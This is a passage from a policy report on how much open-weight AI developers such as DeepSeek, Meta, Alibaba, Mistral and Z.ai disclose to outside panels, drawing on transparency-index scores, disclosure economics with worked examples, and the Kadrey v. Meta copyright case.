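Other people sometimes find the harm before the developer does. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that tracks images of child sexual abuse) and others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also run public databases of AI incidents. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of similar closed models for clues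 to what people do with downloaded ones, and monitor the altered copies that others put online. Developers could also build identifying marks into a model or its outputs, though users can often remove them. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse, but they can't reliably measure the total amount.

### An example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro and also sells access to it, so the model has all three kinds of users. The table lists who would have each kind of evidence if it exists, since DeepSeek may not have kept every record or run every test.

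| Evidence | Holder | Can outsiders rebuild it from the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and licences | DeepSeek; data sellers know their own part | No, though testers can sometimes show that a particular text was included |
| What DeepSeek filtered out | DeepSeek | No, though fine-tuning can show whether the knowledge is still there |
| Use of other models' outputs | DeepSeek; the other developer may have logs of the requests | No |
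| Computing power | DeepSeek; the owner of any rented computers | Partly; the model's size is public, but the number of training tokens may not be |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Anyone who runs them | Yes, as CAISI did |
| Scores of earlier and abandoned versions | DeepSeek and any outside testers | No |
| Abilities with refusals removed | DeepSeek, if it tested them | Largely, with enough computing power |
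| Use of DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek | No |
| Use through other inference hosts | Each host | No |
| Use on private machines | The user, if anyone | No |

If DeepSeek cooperated fully, a panel could obtain any evidence the company had kept, but that evidence would not cover use of the model through other hosts or on private machines. Without DeepSeek's help, an institute could still measure the model's benchmark scores and its abilities with refusals removed. A panel might learn from DeepSeek's unpublished test results why the company's published results put V4 Pro closer to the leading American models than CAISI's did, or that the company chose its comparisons before it knew how they would turn out.

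## Do open-weight developers disclose more when outsiders ask?

A panel has to ask the developer for any records that can't be rebuilt from published weights. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best systematic evidence of how developers respond to such requests. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other American universities have used it to score major developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt for their own products) on how much they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

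### How the researchers score a company

The index has 100 indicators. Each is a question, and a company earns one point if it has published a good enough answer. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data and the computing power used. Thirty cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as whether the company publishes usage statistics or has a procedure for reporting misuse. A company can earn a point even if no one has checked what it disclosed.

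In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to fill in a report on its leading model. Seven did so, including Meta. The researchers wrote reports on six others themselves, because they considered those companies too important to leave out. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral among those six. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

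For these six companies, the researchers relied on company websites, papers, model cards and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking team member searched the Chinese-language material. An AI agent also searched, and found information the researchers had missed on 14 of the after-release indicators for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. The researchers may well have missed other documents too, so the scores of companies that filed no report are probably a little low.

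Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent all 13 companies their draft scores and gave them a week to object. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford has partnerships with IBM, the top scorer, and with Google, and say this did not affect the results.

### Who scored what in 2025

The table gives each company's total score out of 100 and its share of the available points in three areas that matter to a panel: how it acquired its training data, what risks it tested for, and how people use the model.

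| Company and model | Weights public? | Who wrote the report | Total | Data acquisition | Risks | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 60% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | Researchers | 46 | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | Google | 41 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
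| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | Amazon | 39 | 17% | 40% | 20% |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | Researchers | 32 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | Researchers | 26 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | Researchers | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney, V7 | No | Researchers | 14 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
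| xAI, Grok 3 | No | Researchers | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 13 companies average about 41. The five with open weights average 50 and the eight closed ones 35, which seems to favour openness. But IBM and AI21 Labs produce that lead. They average about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, below the closed companies' average. The middle-ranked open developer, DeepSeek, also scored lower than the typical closed developer, since the median closed score is 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, warns readers not to assume that a company which publishes weights will be open about anything else. (HAI is Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.)

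A company's score tracks the kind of customers it has more closely than its release policy. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer scored 72 with a closed model. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk and therefore want to know how the developer built and tested it. Amazon, a partial exception, also sells to businesses but scored only 39. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effect of customers from that of openness or of each company's own habits.

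Releasing the weights earns some points almost automatically. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each got the point for open weights and three of the four points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI, Google and Amazon got none of those four. Anyone with the downloaded files could work out much of this information, so these points are weak evidence of a company's willingness to answer questions.

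*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also found large differences among open-weight models. It graded the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act. Swiss AI's larger Apertus model, designed to comply with the Act, scored highest, with 38 out of 42. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models scored 31, the same as both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and several from Google, although OpenAI and Google mainly release closed models.

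### Training data, risks and usage

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the three best-known open developers, all disclosed how much training data they had used. The only other companies to do so were IBM and Writer. Outsiders need that figure to estimate the computing power of the final training run. DeepSeek also disclosed how long the run took, what hardware it used, who owned it and how the company divided its computing power among teams. These disclosures earned DeepSeek 44% of the computing points, more than any company except IBM and Writer.

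These companies disclosed far less about where the data came from. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned two of the 12 points for data acquisition, and Meta earned four. IBM was the only company to name its sources of licensed data. It was also the only one to describe its data well enough for others to reproduce it and to let outsiders such as auditors examine it. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so the index could not have settled the doubts about contamination in DeepSeek's scores.

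Companies across the industry disclosed much more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. None of the four developers compared here did so. Meta and DeepSeek each earned one of the five points for risks, and Alibaba and Mistral earned none. Alibaba and Meta also earned no points for explaining the safeguards added after the main training. These omissions are serious because the companies cannot correct a model once people have downloaded it.

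All four developers scored zero on usage data. This may be partly because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, but on several indicators a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer told the researchers that they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models, and they scored 80% and 100% on usage. Meta filled in its own report and still scored zero. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own services, whose use they can measure.

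Wan and colleagues note that some of their questions may reflect American assumptions. Chinese companies may report to their government in ways that the indicators don't capture. This might partly explain the zeros that DeepSeek and Alibaba received for monitoring after release, a category that includes questions about how a company coordinates with governments. Such reports would not help an international panel, which has no access to them.

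### Why Meta and Mistral fell

Meta's score dropped from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine stayed exactly the same, and many became stricter, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a company disclosed less. But stricter indicators cannot be the whole reason for the drops, because IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72 on the same list.

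Meta is the clearer case, because it filed its own report and submitted an open-weight model in both 2024 and 2025. It lost eight points on what went into the model, 13 on the model itself and eight on what happened after release. For example, in 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of computing, not the number of chips. Its technical report on Llama 2 described which behaviours it tried to prevent, but it published no technical report on Llama 4 and made no similar disclosure elsewhere. Of the six companies that the researchers have followed every year, Meta scored highest in the first edition, in 2023, and lowest in 2025.

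Mistral's score on what goes into a model fell from 15 points in 2024 to 0 out of 34 in 2025. The researchers scored an open-weight model in 2024 but a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025, so the index counts Mistral as a closed developer. Mistral also filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the questions became harder. The 2025 score is therefore weak evidence about how Mistral treats its open models. The drop does suggest that Mistral publishes much less about a closed model than about an open one, which is relevant to Mistral Large 4 for as long as the company keeps those weights private.

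### What asking achieved

In the first edition, the researchers scored companies only on what they had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and 14 of the 19 they contacted agreed. The companies scored that year disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose to 58, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the increase to these disclosures, which made up about half of the points awarded to AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha.

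The new disclosures varied in value. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used in training. Others explained how they enforced their usage policies. Some clarified that they had not employed people to create training data, which took little effort and gave away nothing. Still, every company scored in both 2023 and 2024, including Meta, published something new when the researchers asked.

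A year later, the share of companies that filed reports in response to the same request fell from 74% to 30% (seven of the 23 contacted), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). All seven had taken part before. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said such transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said its staff were too busy.

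Wan and colleagues name five Chinese companies among those they approached: Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI, Baidu and Zhipu. None filed a report. 01.AI and Baidu declined, and Zhipu never replied. Two people from Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk guide with Zhipu, had helped the researchers make contact, so the companies had an intermediary they knew. They may still have seen little to gain from a good mark in an American ranking, or been wary of putting their practices on record abroad.

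Companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54, against 25 for the others. Part of that gap exists because the companies that chose to take part were already somewhat more open. The researchers tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a list of changes to the model, where writing a report gives no advantage. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap was widest on training data and computing. On 59% of the indicators in those areas, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. A panel cannot recover most of this information from the weights, and in 2025 nobody found it in DeepSeek's or Alibaba's public documents.

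Filing a report did not guarantee a high score. Meta filed one and scored 31, while Anthropic did not and scored 46. Amazon stated in its report that it does not publish the information for 33 of the 100 indicators. Google stated the same for 30 and sometimes gave reasons. Such statements would at least help a panel tell refusals from missing records. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral made none because they did not file reports.

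Companies disclosed more after seeing their draft scores. They corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their totals by nearly ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. DeepSeek commented on its draft although it had not filed a report. Correcting someone else's account is easier than writing one from scratch, and a company has reason to object to a published claim that it hides something. A panel could likewise send a developer a draft profile of its model, with the gaps marked, before publication.

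Asking a specific question can also get companies to disclose what they did not disclose after making a general promise. Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. The 2025 index included an indicator on this, and some companies answered for the first time. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now describe how they protect their weights.

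The index measures only what companies disclose publicly. A panel could instead offer a confidential review by experts who publish only their conclusions. A company that won't publish its data sources might agree to that, because competitors would learn less. But confidential sharing earns no public credit. Wan and colleagues observe that five large American companies, including Meta, scored in the middle of the ranking, and suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If Meta answered mainly because of the public ranking, a private request would give it less reason to respond.

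### DeepSeek's answers to peer reviewers

DeepSeek answered detailed questions from outsiders when it wanted to publish in *Nature*. The journal published its paper on R1 on 17 September 2025, after independent experts reviewed it. Tse and colleagues cite that review as an example of good practice in documenting a model.

DeepSeek's published paper on R1 included information missing from its first account in January 2025. It put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure excludes the base model, which cost far more. The paper also added details about the training data and safety. When reviewers raised the suspicion that R1 had been distilled from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from those models, but that its base model was trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text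 written by other companies' AI.

No one could have obtained the information in that reply from the weights. Readers also have only DeepSeek's word for it, because they cannot check it without the training data. DeepSeek had a strong reason to respond, because an unsatisfied reviewer could have kept its paper out of one of the world's most prestigious journals. Neither international panel controls anything a developer wants as much.

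### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which did not reply to the researchers in 2025, has since become one of the more forthcoming Chinese developers. Its international brand is Z.ai, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). It launched GLM-5.3 as a paid service on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for about two weeks for further safety evaluation and hardening, then published them as promised, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026).

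Z.ai also published results showing that the model had become better at attacking software. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, it completed 105 tasks within a two-hour budget, compared with 29 for the older model. Two months earlier, CAISI had found no published cyber results from Z.ai for GLM-5.2. The new figures are the company's own, and strong hacking scores can also serve as advertising, but publishing them gave governments a warning about the model while its weights were still private.

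Z.ai held back other findings. It says it worked with security teams in China, using its systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, and rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. Only 53 were public when it announced the model. The rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the software's maintainers, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Z.ai opened a public ledger to track which flaws it had disclosed. A panel could see how capable such models have become from counts by type and severity, and from the share that Z.ai's experts rejected as false alarms, without needing the details of each flaw.

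The GLM-5.3 licence requires some large companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai, IlSoftware.it reports. If Z.ai enforces that condition, it will also learn something about how the biggest inference hosts run the model, though nothing about private copies.

A developer that followed the guide Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI would produce much of the evidence a panel wants. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune their own models for harm before release and measure how much harmful capability the safeguards were suppressing. They also recommend comparing the results with what existing tools can do, and testing again after any important change to the data, the training method or the model's ability to act on its own. The guide calls for giving auditors full access before release and publishing evaluation data with the weights. For models that reason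 at length before answering, it recommends documenting whether anyone monitors that reasoning and what risks the monitoring misses.

These recommendations do not bind even Z.ai. The guide reserves the most intensive testing, including third-party audits, for models that surpass the best closed ones. Open-weight models have usually trailed the closed frontier by months, so few releases would qualify. Tse and colleagues cite both international panels as authorities on risk and describe their guide as consistent with the UN panel's approach. But they don't promise the panels any evidence or say how a developer should respond if a panel asks for unpublished test results. Z.ai could follow every recommendation and still show those results only to auditors it had chosen.

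### Mistral's audit and the public pledges

In July 2025, Mistral voluntarily published an environmental audit of Mistral Large 2, an earlier model whose weights it had released. It worked on the audit with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, ADEME. They estimated that training the model and running it for 18 months had produced about 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Wan and colleagues still list Mistral among ten companies that disclosed none of the main environmental figures, presumably because they were scoring Medium 3 instead. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4, a figure that excludes use.

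The environmental audit shows that Mistral can gather detailed internal records and let outsiders examine its methods when it chooses the subject. Environmental figures are probably among the easier records to share, since they reveal little about how a company built its model or how people might misuse it. A panel could not infer from the audit that Mistral would be as open about its risk tests, on which it earned no points.

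Meta, Mistral and Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, each promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, but both joined a separate set of safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised in December 2024.

Meta and Mistral both signed the Seoul promise. Meta has published a framework, but Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that Mistral had not disclosed any risk thresholds, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba. Mistral has since accepted obligations under the EU's Code of Practice. Unlike the Seoul promise, which companies could break with no penalty beyond bad publicity, the Code is backed by a regulator.

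None of these disclosures was a response to an international panel. DeepSeek answered a journal, Mistral published its audit, and Z.ai dealt with security partners it had chosen. The closest case among the four developers was Meta's review of the draft *International AI Safety Report*, which may not have involved any unpublished evidence. If one of them has given a panel something in confidence, the public record might not show it.

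## Does giving away the weights remove the commercial reasons for secrecy?

Companies often refuse to share records because rivals could profit from them. Economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's future cash flows. A closed developer's weights are the clearest example, since anyone who obtained them could sell the same service. An open-weight developer has already accepted that loss. Whether it still has anything to protect depends on how it earns money and on what rivals can't get from the published files.

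### How developers earn money from models they give away

Many businesses would rather pay someone to run a model than buy the servers themselves, so a developer can publish the weights and still charge for access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which bills companies for hosting and running its Qwen models on its cloud. Alibaba's sales of AI products reached 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *„Алибаба“ обучава новия си ИИ модел Qwen с разработени от компанията чипове*. Those sales had at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row. The total doesn't show how much came from models with public weights.

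Developers can also charge their biggest users. In August 2026 Alibaba was planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open-weight Qwen model, according to unconfirmed reports in TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Meta charged the largest cloud companies for Llama 2, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research* by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that reported to the president on open-weight models in 2024.

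Wide adoption has commercial value even when users pay nothing. NTIA describes how a company that releases a model early can make its technology the usual choice, push competitors out, get free improvements from outside programmers and sell licences later. By August 2026 outsiders had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite. A release can also build a company's reputation, which helps it recruit staff and win customers. DeepSeek was little known outside China until it released R1, which made it famous within weeks.

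None of this income requires the company to keep the model itself secret. Rivals can already study the published files, so the developer loses little by confirming the model's size, design and abilities to a panel. Some open-weight developers have also explained their methods. DeepSeek's papers describe its main training steps, and in February 2025 it released some of the software it uses to train and run its models. An open-weight developer has much less reason than a closed one to keep these subjects secret. But a panel gains little from a private briefing on what is already public, and most of the information it lacks is what the developer has chosen not to publish.

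### What rivals still cannot copy

To build a better model, a rival with the weights would still need to know what data the developer used and in what proportions, the order of the training steps, and which experiments failed. NTIA treats the weights as only one component, whose usefulness depends on access to training data, computing power and skilled staff. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that companies across the industry became secretive at about the time their models became worth money, and that secrecy may let them keep more of that money. A company that has published its weights can have the same reason to keep its data and training methods secret.

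Publishing the weights may even make those records more valuable to the developer. Any inference host can sell DeepSeek V4 Pro without having paid to train it, so DeepSeek's lasting advantage over the hosts is its ability to produce the next model. Customers can also leave easily, which increases the developer's need for its next model to be better than anyone else's. Xu and colleagues note that in July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups promoted open weights partly by arguing that they help customers avoid dependence on one supplier.

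Usage records may also be unusually valuable to open-weight developers. Academics quoted by NTIA say that open developers generally lack the user feedback and logs that closed developers use to improve their models. An open-weight developer that runs its own service therefore has a commercial reason to keep its logs private, in addition to its duties to customers.

Xu and colleagues analyse a related conflict mathematically. A developer sets a fee and decides how much technical help, such as documentation and tools, to publish with its model. A business adapts the model for its own product and gains experience with it. The help makes the model easier to adapt, but the business can reuse some of that help if it switches to a rival developer that appears later.

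The developer's best choice depends on how strongly experience with its model ties a customer to it. If the tie is weak, the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee until the customer leaves. If the tie is stronger, it keeps the fee high but withholds some technical help to make leaving harder. If the tie is very strong, customers who know the model well tend to stay, so the developer lowers the fee and publishes more, though still not everything. A developer can therefore have a commercial reason to withhold technical information even if its weights are public. This result is theoretical, not estimated from company accounts, and it covers help for software builders, not test results or misuse reports.

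Hybrid developers have the strongest reason to protect their methods, because the same staff, techniques and perhaps data also produce their closed models. Meta kept even Muse Spark closed for its first six months, and rivals could probably learn something about the closed Muse Wonder from a full account of how Meta trained the open version of Spark. OpenAI has the same problem with gpt-oss and its closed models.

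On 16 November 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company was withholding the weights of its new flagship, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. If Qwen4-Max reuses data or methods from those earlier models, their training records now describe part of a product that Alibaba sells for $1.50 per million input tokens. Alibaba could therefore be more reluctant to answer a request about an older open model than it would have been a year ago.

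Some reluctance comes from the staff time required rather than from concern about rivals. Answering a long list of questions takes about as many hours at a start-up with 50 engineers as at Meta, so it takes a far larger share of the start-up's staff time. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index said its staff were too busy. Still, AI21 Labs and Writer, which are far smaller than Meta or Google, filed detailed reports, so size can't be the whole explanation. The work is hardest for a team that has to reconstruct records long after training, which a team that intends to publish can avoid by keeping them in order as it goes.

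### Developers that publish their data

Some developers intend to publish from the start. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released its first OLMo models in February 2024 with their weights, training code, training data and copies saved during training. It later added a tool that finds passages in the data that match a model's answer. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which scored highest on documentation in the German benchmark. They published its training code and the scripts needed to rebuild its training data. Anyone with enough storage can check whether test questions were in these models' training data.

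Developers that release data tend to be universities, governments or groups with social aims, such as the BLOOM project, and their models tend to be smaller, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025).

Money explains much of this contrast. Ai2 and the Swiss universities don't need model sales to pay for the next training run, and their researchers build careers on published work. They lose little by publishing and gain credit with funders and colleagues. They also chose their data knowing that others would see it. A company that licensed an archive on confidential terms can't publish it later, whatever it earns from the model.

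These examples show that publication is possible, but they are weaker evidence of what a company would do under commercial pressure. Fully open models have tended to trail the best open-weight ones, so their training data would be worth less to a rival. They also give a panel little information about the most capable models.

### Why silence should look like bad news

Economists have a standard theory of when companies reveal what they know. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller who may stay silent but cannot lie about how many apples are in a box that could hold up to 100. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by promising at least three. If the label promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly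 six. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to state the full number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a firm facing its regulator. He calls the decision-maker's attitude "extreme skepticism". This skepticism works if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can tell when someone is withholding information.

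Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, gives a numerical example. Suppose firms are worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If all firms stay silent, buyers offer the average, 1/2. Firms worth more than 1/2 then disclose their value to get a better price. The remaining silent firms are worth 1/4 on average, so those above 1/4 disclose too, and the price offered to silent firms falls to 1/8. This process, called unravelling, continues until every firm has disclosed.

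Most AI developers do not seem to behave like this. In the 2025 transparency index, most companies had not published risk tests with their models. If developers did behave this way, a panel would need no legal powers. It could list the developers that had not shown their tests, and readers would assume the worst about each. The developer with the best results would publish first, and the others would follow.

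In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains the result with a threshold T. A firm with value x discloses it only if x is at least T, where

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

At the threshold, what a firm keeps after paying the cost c equals the average value of silent firms, which is what the audience assumes about any firm that says nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's finding that a higher cost raises the threshold, so more firms stay silent.

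When disclosure is costly, the firms that stay silent include some with average or fairly good news, so an audience that assumes the worst about all of them will often be wrong. The cost can be a proprietary cost, but Smith notes that it can also be the expense of producing and checking the information. The theory therefore applies to overworked start-ups as well as companies with trade secrets.

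### A worked example

In Smith's version, a firm cares about the audience's opinion as much as about its own costs. That assumption suits a company selling its shares, but a developer may care little what a panel and its readers think. The following example is this report's own adaptation of the model, with numbers invented to show the mechanism.

Let x be the quality of a developer's unpublished evidence, for instance how reassuring its risk tests are. It can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. Disclosing costs c, and the audience's opinion is worth a fraction k of its face value to the developer. A developer that discloses earns kx − c. If every developer below some threshold t stays silent, the silent ones average t/2, so silence earns kt/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

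kt − c = kt/2

kt/2 = c

t = 2c/k.

A developer gains from disclosing when x exceeds t. Since x can't be higher than 1, no developer discloses once c is at least k/2. Even a developer with perfect evidence would then gain at most k/2 from the audience's better opinion, which wouldn't exceed the cost of disclosing.

| Developer | Cost c | Value of opinion k | Threshold t = 2c/k | Share that disclose |
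|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Open-weight, little outside pressure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | None |
| Open-weight, more outside pressure | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Hybrid, more outside pressure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | None |

Both open-weight developers in the table have a third of the closed developer's disclosure cost, but one never discloses and the other discloses more often than the closed developer, because they differ in k, the outside pressure they face. An open-weight developer with c = 0.1 would behave like the closed one at k = 1/3, because its ratio of cost to pressure would be the same. The hybrid developer has the same disclosure cost as the closed one, since its records would also reveal how it builds its closed models, but it faces only half the pressure. If its customers cared as much as the closed developer's, it would also disclose above 0.6.

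Publishing the weights probably lowers both c, what a developer loses by sharing evidence, and k, what it loses by withholding it. It lowers c because rivals already have the model. It may lower k because customers can test the model themselves and depend less on the developer's word, and because nobody can threaten to withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Whether anyone can raise k again depends on who still has leverage over the developer after release.

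A panel could offer to keep the evidence confidential. Rivals would then learn less, which lowers c, but the public would see nothing, which may lower k too. Suppose confidentiality halves the second open-weight developer's cost to 0.05. If k stays at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and 80% of such developers share. If k also halves, the threshold stays at 0.4. If k falls to 0.1, none of them share. Confidentiality increases sharing only if it reduces the cost by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit.

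The developer also has to believe the promise. While diplomats were drafting the rules for the UN panel, the International Chamber of Commerce called intellectual property rights "crucial" to discussions of risk and asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research. Companies were therefore worried about their secrets before the panel existed.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every developer has evidence to share, but developers often have none about misuse of downloaded copies. Smith also presents a model, again by Dye, in which a firm may have no information and can't prove that it has none. Even if disclosure is free, some firms with bad news stay silent because the audience can't tell them from firms that know nothing. With the same evenly spread values and a 50% chance that the developer has no evidence, Smith's equation becomes T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is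 about 0.41. A developer with misuse reports would hide them if their value fell below that level.

The model also assumes that whatever a developer discloses is true. In Smith's account, an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit may ensure this, but neither international panel has an auditor inside the companies. A developer could hand over its best ten tests and describe them as typical. Public weights let outsiders check claims about the released model, as CAISI did when it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. An honest open-weight developer might therefore gain more credibility from disclosing such results than a closed one would, which would raise k for that kind of evidence, though nobody can check an account of training data in the same way.

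Assuming a single fixed cost of disclosure is also unrealistic, a common criticism that Smith acknowledges. He distinguishes good news that discourages rivals from good news that helps them. A developer may gladly announce an excellent hacking score, because it shows rivals only that the company is ahead. A developer that has found a cheap way to remove dangerous knowledge from training data would help its rivals by explaining the method. The most useful safety evidence may therefore be among the most commercially damaging to share.

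The example also has only one audience, which always prefers a higher x. In practice, the same hacking score may impress a customer and alarm a government. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng argue that a firm that dislikes risk and doesn't know what its audience wants does best to stay silent about extreme results and disclose middling ones. They cite research on American business schools that found the top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. They also conclude that firms disclose less when rules require disclosure to be entirely public. This strengthens the case for confidential sharing with a panel, at least for results that different readers would judge in opposite ways.

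Finally, the developer in the example decides once and never deals with the same audience again. Smith points out that real companies often reveal bad news voluntarily, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. A developer that expects a panel to ask every year might share a poor result now so that readers believe its good results later. Legal risk can also discourage disclosure, because a list of training data could become evidence against the company that supplied it.

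## What legal risks do training and test records carry?

Publishing a model's weights makes the developer's records less useful to competitors, but no less useful to people who might sue it or governments that might punish it. A list of training data may show that the developer copied books without permission or trained on output from a rival's model. A record of computing power may show that it used chips it was not supposed to have. In the previous section's worked example, these risks add to c, the cost of disclosure.

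### Copyright: what a lawsuit got out of Meta

In the best-documented case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta in California in 2023, accusing it of training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents during a stage called discovery, so Meta had to produce internal messages that it probably would not have published.

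Meta first tried to license books from publishers but found it harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It then turned to "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies of works regardless of copyright, and downloaded the books with BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. *Meta affirme que pirater des millions de livres via BitTorrent* reports that evidence in the case shows at least 81.7 terabytes of downloads through one such site, Anna's Archive, equal to about 31 million books of average Kindle size. It also reports that Meta took another 80.6 terabytes directly from LibGen, a second shadow library.

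A senior researcher at Meta wrote that the company should not use pirated material, and another employee said that doing so should be beyond its ethical limits. Other internal documents suggest that Meta's lawyers advised against licensing, because paying for even one book could weaken a fair use defence, which relies on the American rule that permits some copying without permission. The documents also hint that the decision to use LibGen was escalated to Zuckerberg, although he has said otherwise.

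The authors suing Meta had to press for the evidence about BitTorrent. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let them add claims about it, noting that an earlier reference in the case had indicated Meta was not using it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta* (2026). He also ordered Meta to testify about seeding (uploading files to other users).

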